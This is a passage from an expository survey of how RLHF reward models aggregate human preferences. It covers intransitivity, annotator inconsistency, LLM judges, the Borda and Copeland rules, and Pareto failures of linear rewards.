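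This explanation can also fail. Another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If she follows some ranking on each occasion, that ranking must put A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time, and therefore A above C at least as often. If she picks A over C only 70% of the time, a mixture of rankings can't explain her choices. In general, a mixture of rankings requires p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) to be at most 1, for every way of labelling the options.

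| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, scores one point apart | 73% | 73% | 88% | holds | holds | possible |
| Blue bus, red bus, car | 95% | 50% | 52% | holds | fails | possible |
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails | possible |
| The other adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | holds | fails | impossible |

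Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations of the mixture condition about as often as their statistical test would give false alarms, which is 5% of the time. *Risky decision making* adds that later attempts did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and colleagues disagree. They reanalysed Tversky's lottery experiment and six replications, and found that many individuals violated the weak condition in the way his theory predicts. Both groups can be right about the data, because a person can violate the weak condition without ever having a cyclic preference, as Jim's adviser does.

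Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the mixture model also assumes each choice is a new random draw from the person's set of rankings. A person can give cyclic answers without having a cyclic preference. Someone with the adviser's three rankings who drew one at random before every question would give cyclic answers to a third of all sets of three questions. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would do so a quarter of the time, and someone with one fixed ranking who slips on 10% of comparisons would do so 9% of the time.

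Counting cycles can mislead even when someone makes only one mistake. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 correctly except for one reversed pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cycle, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100 cycles.

### What annotators' labels express

Asking annotators the same question twice would help separate noise from preference, but few preference datasets allow this. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that usually at most one person labels each comparison. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, therefore used two datasets where the same people rated similar material more than once. They rated chatbots' responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, with scores up to 100.

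The same person scored the two items in a pair at least 15 points apart in 20% of near-identical pairs in PRISM and 36% of similar pairs in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because in more than half of those pairs the prompts differed in meaning and one deserved the higher score. Among pairs with equivalent prompts, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

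Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to identical responses. They classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, answers from people with no opinion to report. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Since all 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, we can't use them to estimate what share of all labels has no preference behind it.

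Annotators also differ in how consistent they are. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness rather than being symmetric noise. But random answers would also lower the average for prompts that most people consider very harmful, because the scale stops at 100. Nobody has yet shown that filtering out these annotators produces a better reward model.

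Ratings can drift while preferences stay the same, so these rates may not apply to pairwise comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. But they worry that a person with no preference may produce the same 75% by reacting to wording or to the order of the responses. A Bradley-Terry fit scores A 1.1 points above B in both cases.

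### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two OpenAI models to compare three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21% to 23%, close to what coin tosses would give. For long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It excludes some trios as untestable, so its rates aren't directly comparable.

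A judge with a fixed ranking would match GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate by making mistakes on just over 9% of comparisons. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such mistakes are enough to explain these results. Seven models repeatedly compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly every case, they violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than sampling noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

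Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings and uses one at a time, as Jim's adviser does. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models often predicted new choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model. But the same method found the equivalent of nearly five rankings in one model's answers about which city is larger. Conflicting values are unlikely to explain that, so some of the rankings may reflect systematic mistakes.

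Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found evidence against the mixture account. They had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, and read the choice probabilities from each model's first output token. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking in the weak sense and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. This doesn't contradict Chawla and colleagues' predictive result, since a mixture can predict better than one ranking and still be wrong. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models looked transitive and agreed on which violations were worst and least bad. For three of the models, averaging, which created a cycle for Jim's adviser, created a ranking that matched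 none of the separate sets.

### Cycles among many responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, prove that Condorcet cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their definition, a reward model captures the majority's preferences if the preferred response in every pair has the higher score. This is possible only if there is no cycle. With a fixed number of annotators, at least three, who each rank n responses,

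$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The theorem assumes that all annotators draw their rankings independently from the same Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator fills first place with probability proportional to the weights, then second place from what remains, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

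The case of equal weights, where all rankings are equally likely, shows why the result holds. Three annotators produce a cycle among three given responses with probability 1/18. If the n responses are divided into separate trios, the trios are independent of each other, so the chance that none has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). That is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. Unequal weights change the figure of 1/18, but the bounds keep it from approaching zero.

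The assumption also limits what the theorem can show about a population. If everyone draws preferences from the same Luce model, the share of the population that prefers one response to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Unless weights are tied, that population has no cycles, and the logarithms of the weights are a perfect reward model. Cycles arise in a small panel because its majorities sometimes differ from the population's. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and 101 annotators do so less than 0.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences therefore applies, under their own assumption, to the panel's majority preferences but not the population's.

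Elections provide a partial test. Barbaro and Kurella found a cycle in only about one in 1,600 sets of three alternatives. Equally likely rankings would produce far more, so the equal-weights version clearly fails there. Unequal weights are compatible with the data, because they too imply few cycles in a large electorate. But even at the rate found in elections, the 161,700 sets of three among 100 responses would contain about 100 cycles on average. At least one cycle can therefore be nearly certain even when more than 99.9% of the sets have none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses, and they do not establish how far a reward model must depart from the preferences when cycles exist.

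Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that if two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no scores can reproduce all three splits. The best Bradley-Terry fit to this cycle gives all three responses the same score. Dong and colleagues also find that a reward model that represents responses in more detail loses less information but encounters more such cycles.

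### When the wrong model still ranks well

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to pick the best one, so it doesn't have to predict how often people prefer one response to another. They derive Bradley-Terry by assuming that each response has a true score, each annotator judges it with some personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. If those differences follow a normal distribution instead, a response with a one-point lead is preferred 84% of the time rather than 73%, but the order of the responses is the same. They also trained ordinary classifiers to predict which responses win, and found them a workable alternative to Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs.

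Xu and colleagues' results support this view. Their judge's verdicts contained cycles, but Bradley-Terry scores from a tournament among 20 chatbots still had a rank correlation of 96.4% with a leaderboard based on human votes. Comparing every chatbot with one fixed opponent gave a correlation of 95.0%.

The argument still depends on there being a true order to recover. Jim's adviser has no single order, and a Bradley-Terry fit to her choices would return something closer to a Borda count. Even the right order may not be enough for training, because training averages rewards. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three responses the same way as scores of 0, 1 and 10. But a policy that alternates between the best and worst responses does only as well as one that always gives the middle response with the first set of scores, and much better with the second.

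It therefore matters whether the conclusion of a theorem about reward learning depends on the chooser model or only the proof does. Substituting another plausible model is one way to find out. Sun and colleagues' claim about order still holds when a bell curve replaces the logistic distribution. Liu and colleagues' cycles disappear if an odd number of annotators have single-peaked preferences along one common scale, however many responses there are. A prediction of how many users will prefer a new draft to a rival answer depends directly on the chooser model, and with the cheaper blue bus that prediction was off by 15 percentage points.

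## Which voting rule reward learning applies

A Bradley-Terry fit returns a score for every response even when nobody chooses the way the model assumes. Under idealized conditions, those scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda rule does. But if developers prepare the labels differently, the same loss can implement a different voting rule that satisfies different axioms.

### From logistic loss to Borda scores

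Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and suppose the data contain every pair equally often. With unlimited data, fitting the reward means choosing the scores r that minimize

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

For each other response z, the score r(y) appears in two terms, one for the annotators who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. Since the two shares add up to 1, the derivative simplifies to

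$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

At the minimum this is zero, so

$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left side is y's Borda score, in points per voter, and the right side is the score that the fitted model predicts. The model therefore predicts each response's total correctly, even if it gets every pair wrong.

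Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides includes the comparison of y with itself. The right side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did in 1957. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford all assumed that results follow the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues published a result close to the modern theorem in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

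The theorem requires that the fit use the preference shares for all pairs and that each response's score can vary independently of the others. These conditions are demanding, because a real reward model is trained on a small sample of pairs and computes all its scores with one shared set of parameters. The second condition matters a great deal, because the linear rewards that Ge and colleagues studied can violate even Pareto optimality, which the Borda rule always satisfies.

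### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. This is the earlier five-voter profile with colours in place of letters. Red gets seven points, blue six and green two, so red wins even though three of the five people rank blue first.

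The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. They imply these preferences:

| Pair | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are 18 points off. But red's two shares add up to 140% in both columns, as the equation requires.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. It also depends on green, which nobody ranks first. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. Still, one can argue for red, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over majority support, and mention the classic complaint that it can reward bland responses.

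### Hidden context in pooled labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the theorem to study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. Fitting the reward model then combines the different contexts by Borda score, whether or not the developers know they exist.

In the main example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its mostly well-off customers. The chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. Suppose the mention lowers the response's value by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average user gains 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour the response without the mention, so the reward model learns to score the mention lower.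 Comparisons record which response is better, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from such data, however much of it there is. The reward model's order does match the order of average values if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response.

A simulation tested the theorem using options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Each option above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. Option 1 therefore had the highest average value, but its Borda score only equaled that of option 0.45. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

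Their second experiment used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. For half of the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
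|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling produced a trade-off no one had chosen between the two goals. The experiment does not show that the trade-off followed a Borda count, because the reward models were neural networks trained on a limited sample of pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of that range. The jailbreak figure fell to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Training did not require information about which labels came from which half.

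### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Red's victory violates *majority consistency*, as well as Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. Majority consistency requires a response to win if more than half of the voters rank it first. Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails such basic requirements.

They answer that real labels are usually not vote shares. Developers typically collect only one label per pair, because a second would double the cost of annotation, so the recorded share is either 0 or 1. Developers who collect several labels can replace them with the majority's choice, which also makes the share 0 or 1.

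The derivation above works for these numbers too, since it only requires the two shares for each pair to add up to 1. With zeros and ones, the left side of the equation counts how many other responses y beats, which is the score the Copeland rule uses. In the colour example, blue beats red and green, and red beats only green, so blue wins.

Suppose there are n responses and every annotator has a consistent ranking. The Copeland rule then satisfies all the axioms in question:

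- A Condorcet winner, which includes any response that a majority ranks first, beats n − 1 others, and no other response can do so.
- If the majority's verdicts form a ranking, the response in place k beats exactly n − k others, so the rule returns that ranking.
- If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats everything that y beats, and also beats y.

The last argument can fail when different people label different pairs. If the only labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, all three responses get the same score, even though the only label comparing A and B favors A.

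In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) had already likened reward-model training to finding Copeland winners. Their example is consistent with the Borda theorem, despite appearances, because every pair in it is either unanimous or exactly tied. On such data, the Borda and Copeland rules agree if a tie counts as half a win.

The Copeland result has a technical gap, because the fit has no finite solution when there is a Condorcet winner, and those are the cases Condorcet consistency is about. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) restates a condition that Zermelo and Ford proved. Finite scores exist only if, however one divides the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. On majority labels, no item has beaten a Condorcet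 winner, so raising the winner's score always reduces the loss.

A penalty on large scores fixes this. Siththaranjan and colleagues add λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which adds λr(y) to the right side of the equation. The right side still increases with r(y), so the order of the responses follows the left side, but the penalty determines how far apart the scores are. If the loss is summed over the three pairs in the colour example, the same majority labels give blue, red and green scores of about 1.8, 0 and −1.8 when λ is 0.1, and 5.2, 0 and −5.2 when λ is 0.001.

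### Whose majority the guarantee concerns

If each pair gets only one label, a single annotator's choice counts as the majority. Suppose the five voters represent a large population with the same split, and a different random annotator labels each pair. Blue beats red with probability 60% and green with probability 60%, while red always beats green. Blue therefore comes first 36% of the time and red 40%, even though blue is the population's Condorcet winner and the fit always follows the recorded labels. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three tie.

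If one random annotator labels all three pairs instead, blue comes first 60% of the time. This resembles the InstructGPT procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite. In that procedure, an annotator ranks four to nine responses to a prompt, which produces 6 to 36 pairs. The axioms then hold trivially, because any sensible rule returns a lone voter's ranking. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's consistency in practice "largely incidental" and attribute it to limited budgets.

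Because a reward model learns from many prompts at once, the voting rule also depends on how it scores answers across prompts. For example, thousands of prompts might each offer a choice between a "red", a "blue" and a "green" kind of answer, with one label per comparison. If the model gives each kind the same score on every prompt, it pools the labels, and about 60% of those comparing blue with red favour blue. Its loss is then the population loss from the Borda theorem, so red wins. Single labels lead to the Copeland rule only if the model is flexible enough to fit each prompt's labels separately.

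Majority labels from a small panel don't fully solve this problem, because the majority among a few random annotators often differs from the majority in the population. The table assumes that the model gives all answers of the same kind the same score, and that developers label each comparison with the majority vote of a random panel. The totals are each kind's expected wins against the other two.

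| Label used for each comparison | Labels favouring blue over red | Red's total | Blue's total | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 60% | 1.40 | 1.20 | Red |
| Majority of three | 65% | 1.35 | 1.30 | Red |
| Majority of five | 68% | 1.32 | 1.37 | Blue |
| Majority of the whole population | 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | Blue |

The Copeland result also requires a label on every pair. Suppose everyone ranks four responses in the order A, C, B, D, but the data contain only A over B, C over B and C over D. With a penalty on large scores, C always scores higher than A because C has two wins and A has one, even though everyone prefers A to C. Annotators can compare every pair among nine responses, but not among all the responses that a language model could produce.

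### Other explanations of RLHF's success

If voting rules seldom disagree, RLHF's success may not be surprising. They seldom disagreed in the national elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. When annotators are unanimous on every pair, the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking.

Annotators often agree about which response is better, but far from always. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so most were not simple mistakes. In *Reward-Robust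 RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, and on the rest only one group saw a difference in quality.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on average usefulness rather than majorities. It proves that RLHF can produce a model almost as useful to the average user as the best possible one, if the compared responses come from the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF. A method can therefore succeed by this measure without being Condorcet consistent.

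*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either the annotators' vote shares or the majority label. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, using majority labels instead of vote shares raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% when the training data was MultiPref, but lowered it from 79.4% to 77.7% when it was HelpSteer3. On a second benchmark, majority labels lowered accuracy with both datasets, by 2.2 and 0.6 points. Fang and colleagues also trained a small language model against the MultiPref reward models. With the reward model trained on majority labels, the language model's answers soon got worse, because it learned to score well without improving them.

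These results are only weak evidence against the idea that RLHF succeeds because of majority labels. MultiPref has only two responses per prompt, and with two responses the Borda and Copeland rules both follow the majority. The rules can differ there only through what the model carries over from one prompt to another. Zhang and colleagues' results also show how far real reward models can be from the theorem's ideal. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all the individual votes should give nearly equal scores to responses that split the annotators, but their models favoured one response about as strongly as when annotators agreed.

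A better test would use prompts with several responses and many votes on every pair, including prompts where the Borda and Condorcet winners differ. Researchers could train two otherwise identical systems, one on vote shares and one on majority verdicts, and have new users compare the results. Xiao and colleagues' explanation holds only if prompts where the winners differ are common and the system trained on majority verdicts does clearly better on them. If RLHF succeeds because of agreement, these prompts should be rare, and the choice between vote shares and majority verdicts should make little difference overall. If Oko and colleagues are right, quality should suffer most when the compared responses are unlike the model's own outputs.

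### Tracing the labels

Published descriptions of standard practice differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes reward models fitted to pooled judgments, Zhang and colleagues describe majority votes, and Xiao and colleagues describe a single label per comparison. Developers may also discard samples with high disagreement. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves them out, so it contains few of the profiles on which the rules would differ.

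Which theorem applies therefore depends not only on the loss function but also on how many people labelled each comparison, whether the same person judged all the responses to a prompt, which pairs nobody compared, and what the developers did with split votes. For a reward model that scores similar answers alike across prompts, going from three annotators per comparison to five can change the winner from red to blue.

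## Guarantees when the set of possible responses is unlimited

The theorems that link reward learning to the Borda and Copeland rules assume a fixed list of responses, each of which can be scored independently. But a language model can produce practically unlimited responses to a prompt, and a reward model has to score all of them with one function, including those nobody compared. Two guarantees that can hold for a fixed list may then fail. The function may reverse a preference that everyone shares, and its ranking of two responses may depend on how many near-copies of a third are in the data.

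### One function for every response

Ge and colleagues call their framework *linear social choice*. Each response c has a list of d features, written as a vector x_c, and a reward is a vector θ of d weights:

$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}$$

The features usually come from an *embedding*, the list of numbers a pretrained language model uses to represent a text. All voters are assumed to rank responses by a weighted sum of the same features, each with their own weights.

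Linear rewards can produce only a few of the possible rankings. Ten responses can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but if they have two features, linear rewards can produce at most 90 of these rankings. A classical rule may therefore return a ranking that no linear reward can produce. Restricting the rule to rankings that linear rewards can produce can make it lose properties it otherwise has. The Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, satisfies Pareto optimality in the classical setting but not under this restriction.

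Ge and colleagues proved that fitted linear rewards can violate Pareto optimality under losses including logistic, exponential and hinge loss. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof, but say the theorem stands once it is corrected.) Halpern and colleagues explain why these violations occur. The loss on a comparison falls as the preferred response scores further above the other. If every response has its own score, the fit can adjust one pair without disturbing the rest. But a linear reward uses the same weights to score every response, so widening one gap changes others, and the total loss may be lowest when a pair that everyone ranks the same way is in the wrong order.

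### A reversal with one voter

Hollender and Kraiczy give a minimal example with a single voter, whose weights are (ε, 1), and three responses, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ). If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the voter values a at 0.1, c at 0.009 and b at 0, and so ranks them a, c, b. We then fit a reward with logistic loss, but require the weight vector to have length 1.

| Weight vector | Loss, a over b | Loss, a over c | Loss, c over b | Total |
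|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.995), the voter's own direction | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.689 | 1.98 |
| (0.707, 0.707), which ties b and c | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.49 |
| (1.00, 0.004), the best fit | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.698 | 1.32 |

The best fit gives c a score of about −0.01, below b's score of zero, although the only voter prefers c. Response a is about 70 times as far from b and c as they are from each other. The loss for c over b stays within about 0.007 of its value at a tie whatever the weights, whereas a large first weight cuts each of the other two losses by 0.38. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a "budget" and note that long or common comparisons have more influence over it.

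Without that limit, this voter's own weights multiplied by a large number would fit all three comparisons almost perfectly. But when several voters disagree, the disagreement itself limits the weights, because a large gap in either direction adds a large loss from the voters on the other side.

The simplest case of Hollender and Kraiczy's general construction shows this with three voters, four responses and no explicit limit. Suppose two voters care only about accuracy and one cares only about politeness.

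| Response | Accuracy | Politeness | Fitted score, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly better copy | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Accurate but rude | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.5 |
| More accurate and ruder | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.9 |

All three voters prefer the copy to the original, but the copy gets a lower score. In the other comparisons, the more accurate response is also much ruder, so rudeness predicts what the majority wants, and the fit gives politeness a negative weight. Rudeness alone would overstate the differences in score, so the fit gives accuracy a negative weight too.

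The same construction works for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree D, with D(D + 1) + 2 responses, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two units and suitable bounds on the weights. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

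In each proof, the theorist fixes the size of the function and then chooses responses on which it fails. A developer could avoid one counterexample by using a larger polynomial or network, but with unlimited responses, a larger counterexample would exist. In all these constructions, the two responses in the reversed pair have nearly identical features and scores, so the theorems don't show that a fitted reward will reverse a unanimous preference between two clearly different responses.

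### Balancing the comparisons

Developers can influence which comparisons go into the data, so they could use Hollender and Kraiczy's result that balanced comparisons restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards. Comparisons are balanced if the differences between the compared responses' feature vectors have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. If at least two voters also have different preference directions, the guarantee applies to every pair of responses in the feature space, including pairs nobody compared.

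The proof relies on the symmetry of such balanced data, which ensures that if two weight vectors have the same length, the one closer to a voter's direction has the lower loss for that voter. If the fitted vector θ reversed a difference x that every voter likes, tilting θ towards x without changing its length would bring it closer to every voter's direction and lower every voter's loss. But θ already has the lowest total loss, so it can't have reversed x.

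Comparison lengths may vary as long as they follow the same distribution in every direction. If they tend to be longer in some directions than in others, Pareto optimality can fail again, even with only two features. The abstract of Hollender and Kraiczy's earlier conference version says that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees" in general, but the revised version claims this only for Pareto optimality.

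A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss, which doesn't change which response a linear voter prefers. Balancing the directions is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for underrepresented directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Their theorem describes a continuous spread over all directions, and they leave open how many comparisons would approximate it well enough.

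Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable here. If 51% of votes come from one direction and 49% from another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first direction completely, and to switch completely to the second if two percentage points of the votes change sides. Many developers would prefer a compromise.

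### Rules designed for linear rewards

Replacing split votes with majority labels doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking. But they also prove that every linear rule using only majority verdicts fails Pareto optimality. When no linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, the rule must reverse at least one majority verdict. The labels don't show which verdicts were unanimous, so the rule may reverse one of those.

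Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that also uses the unanimous pairs, called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*:

1. Count how many other responses each response beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. Consider only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Among the responses that such a reward can put first, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
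4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if a majority of voters do, and keeps a winner first if a voter moves it up their ballot. Checking whether a response can take a given place means solving a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The number of these programs grows with the square of the number of responses.

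The guarantee covers only the listed responses. The weights that produce the ranking can also score a new response, but they may violate a unanimous preference about it. The rule also needs a linear reward that satisfies all the unanimous preferences at once, and it returns nothing if there is none. Such a reward exists if every voter's ranking is linear, but Nasipuri and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption without asking for complete rankings.

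Some positive results use the word "unanimity" for a weaker requirement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that several rules for linear preferences are unanimous. Its unanimity axiom applies only when all participants have exactly the same preferences, so it does not cover a pair of responses on which people with different preferences agree.

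### More detailed features

Adding features lets a linear reward produce more rankings, but it can also expose more cycles. Dong and colleagues measure how much a fitted reward's loss exceeds the loss of a perfect predictor of the annotators' vote shares, and split this excess exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as identical, and the *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single set of scores can match.

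Suppose three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two thirds of annotators prefer each response to the next in a cycle. A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same score. A model that uses both features can give all three different scores, but its best fit to the cycle scores them equally. Both models have the same excess loss, but it is entirely embedding loss in the first model and entirely agreement cost in the second.

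In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone can't explain this, because a model with more features can ignore the extra ones and match a smaller model's scores. With unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function, adding features therefore can't raise the lowest possible loss. The intermediate optimum must depend on limited data or on restrictions on the fitted reward.

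### Reversals in a real dataset

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often linear rewards break the two axioms on human rankings. The rankings came from data for the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five participants ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions, represented each question and statement with a 768-number embedding, and fitted a linear reward in two ways.

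One was a standard Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes. The other was a linear program that adds a separate correction to each statement's linear score. The corrected scores must respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. The program minimizes the total size of the corrections plus a penalty for comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. The corrections exist only for statements in the data, so the test used the linear part alone.

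| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, linear program | Other majority pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Other majority pairs reversed, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 31.40% | 28.17% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 29.69% | 24.73% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 26.35% | 16.12% |
| 768 (all) | 2.24% | 0.44% | 22.71% | 1.72% |

With all 768 features, Bradley-Terry reversed about one unanimous pair in 45 and more than a fifth of the other majority pairs. The linear program reversed far fewer of both. But when the embeddings were compressed to between 150 and 500 features, Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the linear program.

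The linear program's advantage at 768 features may largely be memorization. The four statements in each question have three independent score differences, so 500 questions have 1,500 differences for 768 weights to match. With 256 questions or fewer, a linear reward could generally reproduce any rankings, even random ones. The rates in the table are for the comparisons used in fitting, and Nasipuri and colleagues report none for new statements.

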